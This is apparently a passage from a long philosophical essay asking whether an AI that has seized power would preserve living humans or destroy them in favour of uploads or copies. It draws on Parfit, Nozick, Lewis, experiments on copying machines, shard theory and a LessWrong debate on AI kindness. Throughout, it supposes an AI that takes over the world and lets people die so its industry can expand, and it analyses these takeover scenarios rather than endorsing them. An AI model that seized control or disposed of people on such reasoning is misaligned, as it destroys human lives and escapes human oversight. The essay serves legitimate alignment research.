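Chalmers thinks the argument is easiest to resist at its final step, the jump to replacing everything at once. If shipwrights replace a ship's planks one by one, it is natural to say that it remains the same ship, whereas a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. The partly replaced brains might likewise preserve Ana's identity through gradual replacement, but an instant upload has no such intermediate stages. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement. He is inclined to think they would survive destructive uploading too, but he is unsure enough to hesitate before undergoing it.

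Wiley and Koene argue that this compromise is unstable, and that either gradual and instant methods both preserve the person or neither does. They compare three procedures that produce exactly the same artificial brain: scanning and copying, replacing every neuron in place at the same instant, and replacing the neurons slowly.

Replacing neurons in place seems different from copying because nothing has to cross the room. But an artificial neuron can't occupy the same spot as the one it replaces, so the neuron's function always moves a short distance, perhaps 10 to 100 microns. Over a whole brain, these moves add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. The argument is that if a person can survive this, a few more metres shouldn't kill her. A cut-off at any particular distance looks arbitrary, and it would be even stranger if a replica built slightly further away contained slightly less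 of Ana.

Wiley and Koene then make the same argument about speed. Even a slow replacement is quicker than it sounds, since finishing in 100 days means replacing about 10,000 neurons every second, and finishing in one day means replacing a million every second. They see no reason why Ana would survive at one rate and die at a slightly faster one, when the resulting brain is the same. They deny that this is just the puzzle about the heap, because everyone agrees that a heap and a single grain are different, but it is disputed whether slow replacement and copying have different results.

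They are convincing about distance and fairly convincing about speed. They are less convincing when they say that two identical brains could differ in identity only through some extra property that no instrument could detect. A perfect copy of the Rosetta Stone is a copy because somebody made it recently, and that fact is detectable. A critic could say that identity depends on whether a working brain was there throughout, as its functions were transferred bit by bit, and the surgeon's records would show whether it was.

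Wiley and Koene want people to conclude from the argument that both methods preserve the person, but they accept that someone who is sure that copying kills could instead conclude that slow replacement kills too. Schneider and Corabi are pessimistic about both methods.

An AI that decided gradual replacement was safer might not save any time by using it. If it held its industry back for a 100-day replacement, it would lose more time than Greenblatt expects it to lose by moving everyone into shelters, so it would do better to leave people in their bodies.

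### Whether anyone is there

Even if the emulation would be Ana, she would not have survived in any sense she cared about unless it was conscious. To argue that it would be, Chalmers imagines a surgeon gradually replacing the parts of her brain. Throughout, Ana behaves just as she would have without the surgery and keeps saying that she can see the colours in the room. If her consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single tiny component would have ended it. If it faded, she would at some point be seeing in black and white, say, while sincerely reporting full colour, and would be badly out of touch with her own experience. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that her consciousness stays as it was.

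In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen thinks the argument can be resisted by assuming that there are borderline cases of consciousness and that the brain activity behind consciousness works as a whole, so that it can't be split into parts that each contribute their own share. He considers the fading qualia argument the strongest argument that consciousness doesn't depend on what a system is made of, so if it has a weakness, people should be less confident that computers could be conscious.

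In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts, including philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers, how likely it was that various kinds of computer system could in principle have subjective experiences. For brain simulations the median answer was 88% and the mean was 81.3%, higher than for machine-learning systems or any other kind. Caviola and Saad warn that people who take conscious computers seriously were probably more likely to take part, but even so, the median answer left about a one in eight chance that no brain simulation could be conscious.

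### What philosophers believe

The 2020 PhilPapers survey, unlike the one in 2009, included a question about uploading. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the answers of 1,785 philosophers, not all of whom answered every question.

| Question | Accepted or leaned towards | Number answering |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a brain with a digital emulation | Survival 27%, death 54% | 1,016 |
| Teletransporter that uses new matter | Survival 35%, death 40% | 1,575 |
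| Personal identity | Psychological view 44%, biological view 19%, further-fact view 15% | 1,615 |

In 2009, more philosophers favoured survival than death in the teletransporter case. The new figures appear to reverse that result, but PhilPeople warns against comparing the two because the new survey covered a much broader group. The uploading sample is also unusual, because only a sixth of the philosophers had to answer that question and most of the others in the sample had volunteered to answer extra questions.

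44% of philosophers hold a psychological view, and at most 27% could both hold one and think uploading is survival. If the samples are roughly alike, then, more than a third of those who hold a psychological view don't think uploading is survival. They might think survival requires psychological continuity to have its normal cause, or they might doubt that an emulation would be conscious. Doubt about consciousness would also help explain why more philosophers choose death for uploading than for the teletransporter, though the survey didn't ask for reasons.

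People who study the problem professionally are divided, and the largest group thinks Ana dies. Their opinions don't settle what happens to her, but an AI would need to know something they don't to be almost certain that she survives.

### How much doubt would be enough

The AI would have to be almost certain that uploading doesn't kill people before it chose to upload them. Suppose it cares for particular people, would give up a millionth of its resources to keep them alive, and places no value on a replica of a dead person. If it thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that uploading kills, it values uploads 99.9% as much as living people, which is the break-even point for the choice condition from the discussion of costs. If it thinks the chance is any higher, it leaves people in their bodies.

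So an AI that is 99% sure Ana would survive the scan still shouldn't scan her. Doubt about consciousness is enough to rule it out, even without any doubt about personal identity. If the AI shared the experts' median estimate, the probability it gave to the emulation feeling nothing would be over a hundred times the threshold.

A superintelligent AI might be much less uncertain than philosophers, and could perhaps work out which physical systems are conscious. Personal identity is harder because, as Wiley and Koene themselves argue, no measurement of the finished brain could reveal a difference. The AI would have to become 99.9% confident by argument alone. It could do so, for good reasons or bad ones, but an AI that was ordinarily open-minded about the question would not scan Ana.

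Gäb calls uploading a shot in the dark but thinks that one should probably do it despite such doubts, and IEET's *Can we upload our minds?* considers the same reasoning. This reasoning is meant for someone who is about to die and has nothing to lose, but Ana is healthy. An AI that took this advice seriously could leave her alone and offer her the scan on her deathbed.

### If there is no fact to be wrong about

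The argument from doubt doesn't work on an AI that thinks there is nothing to be unsure about. Parfit describes a club that stops meeting and, years later, some of its members start meeting again under the same name and rules. Someone could know everything that happened and still ask whether this is the old club or a new one just like it. Parfit thinks this question is empty because the two answers only describe the same events differently, and that questions about personal identity can be empty in the same way.

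An AI that took this view of Ana would know that her body had stopped working and that a computer had her memories. It would not think there was a further unknown fact about whether she had died, so it would not weigh a probability that she had died against the saving. Gäb would call this a mistake, because he thinks the emulation's experiences will either be his or not, but the AI need not agree with him.

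To scan Ana on these grounds, an AI would have to be about 99.8% confident that there is no fact of the matter about whether she survives. If it were only 99% confident and divided the remaining 1% evenly between survival and death, its credence that the scan kills her would be 0.5%, which is five times the threshold. The AI would also have to be nearly certain that the emulation was conscious, since thinking that identity is an empty question doesn't remove doubt about consciousness.

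An AI this confident on both points would still have to decide what it valued about Ana. If it cared only about her memories and character, it would scan her for any saving, however small. But if even a hundredth of its care was for the living woman, losing her would outweigh the saving, and it would not scan her.

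## Copies made while the original lives

In the second half of Parfit's teletransporter story, the traveller is still alive after being copied, so unlike someone destroyed by an upload, he can say that he never went anywhere. He presses the button as usual, but he stays conscious and nothing seems to happen. The attendant hands him a card explaining that a new scanner records people without destroying them, and tells him that he can soon talk to himself on Mars over the intercom. Then a man in a white coat takes him aside and tells him that the new scanner has been damaging hearts. He will be quite healthy on Mars, but on Earth he should expect to die within a few days.

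The traveller's Replica on Mars tries to comfort him. The Replica loves the traveller's wife, will help her care for the children and will finish the book the traveller was writing. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case because the traveller's life is a short branch that will soon end, while the Replica's life is the main line and continues on Mars for another forty years.

Suppose the AI can scan brains without harming them. On Monday it scans everyone, and an emulation made from Ana's scan wakes up in the simulated town while Ana goes home. On Wednesday Ana visits her sister, whom she hasn't spoken to for a year, and they make up. On Friday the AI's factories reach Ana's street, and the AI lets her die. Suppose also that the emulation is conscious, so the only question is whether it is Ana.

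### Why the copy looks like someone else

When the traveller pinches himself, his Replica feels nothing. Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, accepts that they are fairly clearly two people. Ana and her emulation seem to be two people for the same reason. If the emulation isn't Ana on Thursday, it is hard to see how her death on Friday could make it her.

Suppose the AI instead lets Ana die on Tuesday, or an hour after the scan, or at the moment of the scan. Each change takes away more of her life, so it would be odd if losing the last few minutes saved her. The last case is a destructive upload, so this series of steps suggests that a destructive upload kills her. Chalmers used a similar series to reach the opposite conclusion, shortening gradual replacement until it became a destructive upload that Ana survives.

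Parfit argues that the traveller's prospects aren't nearly as bad as ordinary death, without trying to show that the Replica is the traveller. He defends this by finding a less frightening case for each of the Branch Line's two disturbing features.

First, nobody will remember the traveller's last days. Parfit had taken sleeping pills that erase the memory of the half-hour before sleep. Someone who takes one is also on a short branch, since they will forget whatever they think or decide in that half-hour. If they solve a problem, they have to write their later self a letter. Parfit once found such a letter under his razor, and he did not think anybody had died.

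The two lives also overlap. Parfit imagines dividing his mind for ten minutes during a physics exam, so that each half can try a different method, and then reuniting it to write up the better answer. While it is divided, neither stream of thought is aware of the other, but both are his. He concludes that a short overlap matters little, though a long one would matter more. If the Replica had split off forty years ago, dying while the Replica lived on would be better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as survival.

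The comparisons with the sleeping pill and the exam are less reassuring than they look, even though the overlap lasts only four days. The person who takes the pill wakes up with the same brain, and the two streams in the exam rejoin. Weaver and Turri note in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* that in a 1971 paper Parfit gave two reasons for saying that only one person takes such an exam: the mind soon reunites, and there is only one body. Ana and her emulation never reunite, and they don't share a body. By 1984 Parfit thought that neither the body nor the brain mattered much in itself, so he could set these differences aside, but someone who isn't already convinced of that has little reason to.

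Parfit admits that his view is especially hard to believe in this case. Before pressing the button, the traveller can look forward to forty years on Mars. Afterwards, he has to direct his concern back to the moment of the scan and then forward into the other life. Parfit thinks this is difficult in the way any unfamiliar mental exercise is, and that the difficulty is no evidence against his view. Read (2015), in *The Tale Parfit Tells*, disputes the moral of the story using *The Prestige*, a novel and film about rival magicians. In the film, one magician uses a machine that duplicates him at every performance, and one of the two resulting men drowns under the stage each time. Few viewers think the drownings hardly matter.

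*Fission, sameness, and survival* points out that the psychological relation Parfit cares about also holds between the branches. On Thursday, Ana and her emulation share nearly all their memories, plans and habits. If relations like that amount to survival, each seems to be surviving as the other while both are alive, which isn't what anyone ordinarily means by survival.

### The rule against branching

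Philosophers call the division of one person into two fission. The commonest way of dealing with it is to say that psychological continuity makes someone the same person only if it doesn't branch. Parfit writes this as a formula,

PI = R + U,

where PI is personal identity, R is his Relation R, and U is the fact that R holds between the earlier person and only one later person.

If the formula accepts any reliable cause, it implies, strangely, that Ana stopped existing on Monday when the emulation woke up, although nobody had touched her. From then on, two women were continuous with the Ana of Sunday, so neither was her. On this account, the woman who went home was a new person, and she had existed for only four days when the AI let her die on Friday. Parfit recognizes that the rule can end someone's existence without anyone around them noticing.

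If R must have its normal cause, the emulation isn't a candidate to be Ana, so she goes home on Monday and dies on Friday. This version is closer to Parfit's own Branch-Line Case, in which the traveller is still on Earth and about to die.

Like Olson, the philosopher Bernard Williams objected that whether a later person is me shouldn't depend on what happens to somebody else. He also thought that something as important as identity couldn't depend on a trivial fact. Parfit finds both requirements plausible but argues that no plausible criterion of identity can meet them. He sees this as another reason to stop caring about identity.

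*Personal identity and division* (Speaks, 2018) gives an example that makes this persuasive. Suppose the only way to save someone is to transplant the two halves of their brain into new bodies, and each operation has a 60% chance of working. If the surgeons try both, there is an 84% chance that at least one person wakes up. But under the no-branching rule, the patient survives only if exactly one operation works, which has a 48% chance. A patient who cared about identity should therefore ask for one operation instead of two, but almost nobody would.

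So a second success isn't a disaster. But the two people in that example have equal claims, whereas on Monday Ana has her whole brain and the emulation has none of it. She may still lose nearly everything on Friday.

If Parfit is right, she loses very little. He allows that division might be slightly worse than ordinary survival, since having a double would be uncanny and having both people write the same book would be pointless. It might also be slightly better, because one could become a novelist and the other a philosopher.

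### The closest continuer

Robert Nozick (1981), in *Personal Identity through Time*, accepts that who I am can depend on who else is around. On his theory, a later person is me if they are my closest continuer and are close enough. His example is the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis scattered. If three members had kept meeting in Istanbul and all the others had died, the three would be the Vienna Circle. But if nine others had also kept meeting in America, that group would be the Circle and the Istanbul group only an offshoot.

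The theory doesn't specify which kinds of closeness count, or how much each counts. On most weightings, Ana is her own closest continuer on Tuesday, because she has both the same mind and the same brain as on Sunday. So she is the one who makes up with her sister and dies on Friday.

It is less clear what happens on Saturday. If we judge closeness day by day, the emulation is now the closest continuer left, and Ana seems to become a woman who was someone else all week. If we judge it over whole lives, the emulation might have been the closest from the start, since it goes on for decades and the woman at home lasted four days, in which case it wasn't Ana who visited her sister. Parfit reports that Nozick, too, thought such brief overlaps couldn't rationally have much significance. That is a sensible view of what matters, but it doesn't settle who died on Friday.

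Brown (2024) uses the theory in *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?* to argue that people could survive destructive and gradual uploading, and suggests that a copy made beside a living person is arguably just a duplicate. If that is right, an AI that wants Ana herself to live in the town has a reason to destroy her brain on Monday, because the emulation might be someone else if she lives four more days. The no-branching rule gives the AI the same reason. It is hard to believe that caring for Ana could require killing her sooner.

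### Two people all along

David Lewis tried to keep the ordinary belief that identity is what matters. In *Survival and Identity* (1976), he treats a person as a series of stages, much as a road is a series of stretches. Two roads can share a stretch before they fork, and on his view two people can share stages before what seems to be one person divides. So there were two women in Ana's kitchen on Sunday, Short Ana, who dies on Friday, and Long Ana, who goes on in the town. They had the same childhood and drove the same bus because they shared those stages.

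Lewis thinks that in ordinary life we count people as one for as long as they share all their stages, so on Sunday it was correct to say that one woman lived there. But if she had asked then whether she would be alive in a week, there would have been no single answer.

On this view, nobody stops existing on Monday or moves anywhere on Saturday. But the woman the AI lets die on Friday had lived all of Ana's life, and she shared all but the last four days of it with the copy.

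In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit objects that Lewis can't hold both that the psychological relation is what matters and that survival is what matters. On Sunday, Short Ana has the right psychological relation to the emulation's future, so if that relation is what matters in her survival, she has what matters. Yet that future belongs to Long Ana, and Short Ana will be dead. Short Ana doesn't survive just because she shares the present with someone who does. Parfit compares Lewis's view to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

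### One person in two places

In *Uploading and Branching Identity* (2015), Michael Cerullo argues that identity can branch. He holds that consciousness continues wherever a person's psychological structure continues, even in more than one self. After a scan that leaves the brain unharmed, it continues in both the brain and the upload. On this view, Ana both goes home and wakes up in the town on Monday, and one of her branches ends on Friday.

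Taken literally, Cerullo's claim breaks the rule that two things identical to a third are identical to each other. Cerullo has to either give up that rule or use "continue" to mean something looser than identity. The looser meaning may be enough for Ana on Sunday, who can expect both futures.

The emulation does less for Ana as she is on Thursday, because it continues her from Monday, when the AI scanned everyone. Nothing continues the woman who made up with her sister on Wednesday. The sister's emulation doesn't remember the reconciliation either, so the two emulations in the town still aren't speaking.

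The AI could prevent that by scanning everyone again on Friday and updating the emulations. For Parfit and Cerullo, this would remove most of the loss, since the loss on Friday is a stretch of life that no surviving branch contains. It would make no difference on the biological view, because the organism that was Ana would still be dead. On Lewis's view, it would save Short Ana, because her days at home would be linked to later stages in the town and her last stage would no longer come on Friday.

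### What most people think

The no-branching rule and the closest-continuer theory both assume that one person can't be in two places at once. Philosophers often present this as part of the ordinary idea of a person, and Weaver and Turri tested whether it is. They gave each of 100 people in the United States, recruited online, a story about a man called Derek stepping into a teletransporter on Earth. In one version, a figure steps out on Venus, where Derek's wife hugs him. In the other, a second figure also steps out on Mars, where Derek's mother hugs him.

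In the version with one figure, Derek's mother greeted a delivery person, and 86% of readers said that Derek had hugged his wife and somebody else had hugged his mother. In the version with two figures, 70% said that Derek had hugged both women. When Weaver and Turri asked where Derek was at the end, 56% of those who read about two figures ticked both planets, compared with 2% of the others.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 101 new people and a story in which doctors put half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies. This time 73% said he had hugged both his wife and his mother. In later experiments, people still judged that one person was in two places when the separation lasted a week and the two bodies changed in different ways. Other psychologists had found similar judgments about duplicated animals and an iceberg that splits in two.

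The results count against the claim that ordinary people find branching absurd. They fit Cerullo's view, and also a conclusion of *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, that people have a very minimal idea of what survival takes. But we can't learn much about Ana from them, because in both of Derek's stories the original body is gone. If he had still been at home on Earth, people might have said that he had never left.

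Some people may also have answered loosely. At least some said that Derek had hugged both women but not that he was on both planets. *One—But Not the Same* argues that "the same person" can be used in a sense that leaves open whether there is one individual or two, and that studies like this one need to account for this. The answers of a majority of people online do show that an AI which thought Ana survives Friday would be making a fairly natural judgment, but they can't make that judgment true.

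### A thousand copies

An AI can run any number of emulations from one scan. If it wants a thousand people in its town, it could scan a thousand people, or it could scan Ana and run her a thousand times. Both plans use the same computing power, but the second avoids the time needed to gather the other 999 people, and time is most of what an AI gives up by saving people.

If the AI cares for particular people, the plan fails completely, because Ana's neighbours are dead and extra copies of Ana do nothing for them. Parfit says that division could be better than ordinary survival because it doubles the years a person has to live, but here only Ana would gain those years. A thousand emulations that each run for forty years would give her forty thousand years, as much life as a thousand people would have had, and her neighbours would get none of it.

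An AI that cares for a kind could be easier to satisfy, depending on what it counts. If it counts minds, a thousand copies of Ana may count as a thousand. The copies would also grow apart. Williams, in a passage that Parfit quotes, imagines many copies of a woman called Mary Smith, who have different experiences and become more and more individual. After ten years the thousand Anas would have different friends and grudges, but they would all remember the same mother and the same bus route. An AI that valued the variety of human lives would have lost nearly all of it.

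If the AI counts experiences instead, it has to know whether identical copies share one experience or have one each. Nick Bostrom argues in *Quantity of Experience* (2006) that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences. One of his reasons is ethical. In a big enough universe, every experience a human brain can have probably already occurs somewhere. If duplicates added nothing, neither torturing someone nor preventing torture would then change the amount of suffering in the world.

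On Bostrom's view, a thousand Anas drinking the same tea in identical kitchens have a thousand pleasant mornings. On the opposite view they have one, and the AI could switch off 999 of the computers without losing any experience. If the AI gave each kitchen slightly different weather, the experiences would differ, and there would be a thousand of them on either view. Bostrom also argues that the number of experiences needn't be whole, because a computer that only partly duplicates its work, or has unreliable components, can produce a fraction of an extra experience.

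An AI that cares about the amount of happy human experience could therefore fill its town with copies of one scanned person and, by that standard, do as much good as if it had saved a thousand people. This is a reason to worry about the standard, because almost everyone the AI was supposed to help would be dead.

### Good done to the copy

Suppose the emulation has a lovely flat and decades of good health. The AI might count this as a benefit to Ana and think that it has made up for Friday.

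Parfit discusses a similar question about guilt. A judge gives the traveller's Replica, called Backup, a life sentence for a serious crime that the traveller on Earth once committed. Backup protests that he didn't exist at the time. Most people would side with him, and if they think the traveller's guilt doesn't pass to Backup, they should probably also think that a gift to Backup doesn't fulfil an obligation to the traveller.

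Parfit thinks this reaction depends on a false belief in some deep further fact that makes a person who they are. But giving up the belief doesn't help the AI. He concludes that if guilt requires that fact, nobody ever deserves punishment. By the same reasoning, an AI might decide that nobody is ever owed anything for a past wrong, but it still wouldn't have compensated Ana.

He also accepts that while the traveller and the Replica are both alive, it makes a real difference which of them will feel a pain. The same must be true of comfort. If Ana spends Thursday night frightened and alone, the emulation's pleasant evening doesn't make hers any better. Even if Cerullo is right that both evenings are Ana's, the good one doesn't cancel the terrible one.

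The copy's good fortune may still be worth something to Ana. Parfit's traveller says that his Replica's promises console him a little, and that dying with a Replica isn't quite as bad as simply dying. Ana might feel the same if somebody told her about the flat. Telling her would be a kindness, like promising a dying woman that her children will be looked after.

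## Whether care for a person carries over to a replica

Ana's sister also has something to lose. Suppose she and Ana make up on Wednesday after a year of silence, and that night the AI scans Ana, destroys her body and leaves an exact replica in her bed. The replica is flesh and blood, like the one in Parfit's teletransporter, so there is no need to doubt that she is conscious. On Thursday the replica calls the sister to say how glad she is that they are talking again. On Friday the AI tells the sister what it has done.

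The sister could go on loving the woman on the phone as if nothing had happened, or she could mourn Ana. If the first reaction is right, an AI that loved people as deeply as anyone has could replace them all with replicas and lose nothing it cared about, even if it didn't believe the replicas were the same people. Love would then not be care for particular people, because an equally good substitute would satisfy it.

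### Loving someone for their qualities

Blaise Pascal wrote in the *Pensées* that nobody ever loves a person, only qualities. A man who loves a woman for her beauty will stop loving her if smallpox destroys it, although she is still alive. Simon Keller defends a modern, less gloomy version in *How Do I Love Thee? Let Me Count the Properties* (2000), arguing that people love their partners for their properties. If the sister loves Ana because Ana is funny, stubborn and loyal, she has the same reasons to love the replica, which has those qualities to exactly the same degree.

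In *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), Niko Kolodny objects to the quality view, which holds that my reasons for loving someone are her qualities. Those qualities would be equally good reasons for loving anyone else who had them, so I ought to accept a double in her place. Suppose the AI had made the replica while Ana was alive and offered the sister a swap. On the quality view, the sister would have no reason to mind, and if the replica were slightly funnier, she would have a reason to accept.

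Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People may come to love someone because of her characteristics, but they love the person herself, and their love doesn't transfer to somebody who has those characteristics to a higher degree. In *Love's Bond* (1989), he explains that romantic partners don't look for someone better because they have formed a "we" that is now part of each partner's identity. Wanting to exchange the other person would therefore mean wanting to destroy part of oneself.

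This explains why the sister would refuse the swap better than it explains what she should feel on Friday. By then nobody is asking her to leave Ana for someone else, and the replica wants to continue the same relationship with her. A man who would never have left his wife for her identical twin might still find, as a widower, that he loved the twin.

A supporter of the quality view could also count facts about the past as qualities. Ana shared a bedroom with her sister for twelve years, and perhaps the replica didn't, because she came out of a machine on Wednesday night. This would explain why the sister's love might not carry over to the replica, but the supporter would have to give up the claim that the replica has everything the sister loves.

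### Shared history

Kolodny thinks the reason for loving someone is the relationship, the history two people share and are still adding to. That explains why the sister doesn't love strangers who have Ana's sense of humour, and why she would go on loving Ana if Ana lost it.

Christopher Grau defends a related view in *Love and History* (2010), building on Robert Kraut's comparison between love and proper names. A name keeps referring to the person who was given it, even if someone else comes to fit her description better. Love similarly stays attached to one particular person.

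The replica remembers the whole history. But if she began to exist on Wednesday night, she never shared a bedroom with anybody and has known the sister for only two days. So whether the sister's love should carry over depends on whether the replica is Ana, and the sister can't use her feelings to settle that.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit discusses Williams's example of Mary Smith, a woman who exists in many copies, and agrees that loving a type of person would be very unlike ordinary love. A man who loved one of fifty Greta Garbos, and would be just as happy with any of the others, would not care much about a shared history. But Parfit says that if he himself loved Mary Smith and she went through a replicating machine, he would love her Replica, and ought to. A single Replica who takes her place would remember how they met and still have the plans they made, and Parfit thinks nothing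 more about their history is worth wanting.

He does allow that people can want to keep their actual wedding ring rather than an exact copy, and he treats the wish to keep the same body as a similar sentiment. Such a sentiment might be enough to make an AI leave Ana alone. If the AI felt about her body the way many people feel about a wedding ring, it would probably value her replica below the break-even point.

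The sister can also love the replica without feeling that the replica makes up for Ana, just as a man can love his second wife and still miss his first. She might owe the replica a great deal, since the replica loves her and is about to have a terrible Friday too, and still be right to mourn Ana. Parfit's argument is convincing about how the sister should treat the replica, but less so about whether she has lost anyone.

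An AI that had taken over the world would have little shared history with most people. It might once have helped Ana with a bus timetable. If care for particular people needed a relationship like the sister's, the AI could care in that way about very few of the eight billion people it was deciding about.

### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something better. This kind of attachment does not require a relationship with the thing.

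Some things have what Cohen called personal value. He had used the same pencil eraser for decades and would not have exchanged it for a better one, though he didn't expect anyone else to care about it. Other things have particular value, which gives everybody a reason to preserve them. We value an old college or a painting as the particular thing it is, not just for the amount of value in it. Somebody who cared only about the amount would be glad to melt down a bronze statue to cast a slightly better one.

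An AI with Cohen's attitude would have a reason to keep Ana instead of swapping her for a replica, or for someone a little wiser and happier, because she exists and is valuable. It would have this reason even if it had never met her. Cohen didn't think the reason always outweighs others, but the AI saves so little by scanning people that the reason wouldn't have to be strong.

The conservative attitude could fail to protect her in two ways. First, an AI that takes people to be patterns could say that it is preserving the valuable thing that already exists and discarding only what it was written on, though a conservative about books might reply that the manuscript is worth keeping too. Second, the attitude protects whoever exists when the AI acquires it. If the AI acquired it after the simulated town was already running, it would protect the people in the simulation instead.

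### The copying machine

People seem to prefer originals from an early age. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), Bruce Hood of the University of Bristol and Paul Bloom of Yale showed children aged three to six a scientific-looking machine that appeared to copy whatever went into it. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, the machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped in the duplicates. After the children watched it copy something dull, such as a block of wood, the experimenters offered to copy a toy each child had brought from home.

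Children were less likely to accept a copy of a toy they were attached to and slept with than of a toy they merely liked. Allan (2017), in *The Comfort of Childhood Toys and Attachment*, an article for a women's health blog, gives the numbers for the attached children. Four refused to let the machine copy the toy at all. Of the 18 who agreed, 13 turned down the copy. So 17 of 22, or 77%, insisted on the original in one way or the other. (The university puts the share who refused outright at a quarter, which is more than four in 22.)

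In the second experiment, Hood and Bloom put a metal goblet in the machine. They told some six-year-olds that it was special because it was made of silver, and others that it had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. The children thought a copy of the silver goblet was worth as much as the original, but they often valued the Queen's goblet above its copy. The goblets looked the same, so the children must have been responding to something they couldn't see.

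*Cognitive Metaphysics* takes the toy experiment to show that children focus on a particular object more than on its properties. Medieval philosophers called this particularity haecceity, or "thisness". Hood and Bloom instead think children believe in an invisible essence that no machine can copy. If they are right, the children may have turned down the copies because they thought them defective, and someone who loves only qualities would do the same.

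A later experiment makes this more likely. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* (2012), children saw the machine apparently duplicate a live hamster. Most believed the second hamster had the first one's physical traits, such as a broken tooth, but Scientific American reports that about half doubted it had the same memories. When the experimenters introduced the first hamster by name, as Dax, about 70% doubted that its mental traits had been copied. A child who thinks a copied rabbit won't remember her has an ordinary reason to want the original back. These experiments don't show how she would treat a copy she believed was perfect.

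Unlike Ana's sister, the children could also still have the original. According to the university, a girl in Bristol called Laurel lost her toy mouse for good. Somebody knitted her a new one from a photograph, and she was delighted with it but never became as attached to it. She had noticed that it looked different, though, so her case is weak evidence about exact copies too.

Upbringing seems to affect which originals people care about. *Individualism and the Extended-Self* asked people in the United States and India to rate the value of originals and identical duplicates. Americans rated a celebrity's sweater 78.5 on average and its duplicate 28.6. Indians rated them 59.9 and 49.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet both groups rated an original moon rock about 30 points above its duplicate. Allan adds that few children are reported to have attachment objects in cultures where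 families sleep together. If experience can shape human attachments this much, an AI's attachments could depend heavily on how people train it.

### What training leaves open

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), is an account of how learning produces values. They think a person's values are many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each active in certain contexts. Reinforcement builds these shards. For example, when a baby happens to reach for a cup of juice and tastes the sugar, the brain's reward system strengthens whatever mental steps led to the reaching. The baby is then more likely to reach for juice the next time it is in view. As the child learns how the world works, the same shard begins to favour plans, such as crawling to the kitchen where the juice is. The child now values juice, not the reward signal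 that strengthened the shard.

Pope and Turner expect something similar in AIs trained by reinforcement. Suppose training rewards an AI for helping people, all of them living humans who have never been copied. One shard might favour plans that are good for these people, and another plans that are good for minds like theirs. Both would lead to the same actions and receive the same reinforcement. They would first lead to different actions when the AI was able to copy someone.

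Langosco and colleagues showed something like this on a small scale in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right always led to it. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end.

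Stuart Armstrong calls the general problem model splintering: a concept works well until the world changes and the features that usually go with it separate. The concept of a person usually goes with a living body, a set of memories and a single unbroken history, and Ana's scan separates these. Armstrong wants AIs to notice when this happens, work out the different ways of extending the concept, and then ask people which they meant or choose something acceptable under all of them. Leaving Ana in her flat is good whether the AI is meant to care about these particular people or about minds like theirs, so a cautious AI would do that.

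But we have no reason to assume that an AI that seized power would be cautious in Armstrong's way. It might have settled on one reading long before, as the agent in the video game did. It could also have both shards. Real shards may not combine simply, but if their influence added up and the AI would give up a millionth of its resources overall, the shard for these people would need only a little over a thousandth of the total influence to keep Ana alive.

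Language models are trained on text that includes novels about uploading and a good deal of philosophy about teletransporters. They learn from it what people say about such cases, and people disagree. A model that runs as thousands of simultaneous copies might tend to treat people as patterns too, though that is only a guess. There seem to be no tests from 2025 or 2026 of how language models judge uploading, duplication or their own copying.

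### Whether the concern survives reflection

An AI that starts out caring about the people who exist might change its mind when it thinks harder about what it cares about. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, expected that it would in a 2023 exchange with Christiano. He said a kind agent could give most weight to the minds that exist now, or to all the minds that could exist. He thought it more likely than not that he himself would end up giving no special consideration to those who happened to be alive in 2022.

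Habryka compared the idea of caring about existing beings to the belief that it is important to have one continuous stream of consciousness with a good past and a good future. That belief makes sense while nobody can copy themselves or edit their memories. Once people can, he expects both ideas to break down in ways that depend on where each mind started.

Christiano took this as a claim about human nature and doubted it. He didn't believe that humans, given enough time to think, would eliminate 99% of their kindness towards existing creatures. Even if an AI did, enough might remain, because an AI that was at first willing to give up a millionth of its resources would still give up 10⁻⁸, ten times Greenblatt's upper figure for what it takes to keep people alive.

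But Habryka thought that on reflection kindness would turn out to be about something else, not that it would shrink. He compared people today to someone from a pre-modern society who can't understand why later generations do nothing for the gods in the sky. Those generations are no meaner, but they no longer think in terms of gods. An AI could similarly keep all of its kindness and stop thinking of Ana as something to be kind to.

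Greenblatt found it implausible that most humans would, after reflection, want to end the lives of people who wanted to go on living. He could imagine deciding to shut down copies of himself so that the resources could do more good, partly because he would already accept that today. He also expected many people to make trades and commitments before they had finished reflecting, so that their present concerns would keep their influence. Habryka replied that "preferences" is no clearer a concept than "kindness", and that an AI might respect people's preferences in a way Greenblatt would not endorse.

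Another participant argued that agents avoid reflecting in ways they can predict will lead to a result that horrifies them, so an AI that started with any kindness would steer towards something it could still recognise as kind. Shard theory suggests much the same, since a shard that favours existing people would oppose any plan that would foreseeably remove that shard. Habryka answered that the process wouldn't feel horrifying to the AI. He knew people who had reasoned their way to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, and who were quite content with reasoning he found horrifying.

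People disagree partly about whether favouring what exists is a mistake. Habryka lists status-quo bias among the things reflection would remove. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* notes that common-sense morality gives extra weight to people who are alive now, and thinks this is somewhat implausible and unlikely to be stable. Cohen thought about the preference for existing things for a long time and concluded that it was not a bias. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), Jacob Nebel uses Cohen's view to argue that some attachment to the status quo is rational.

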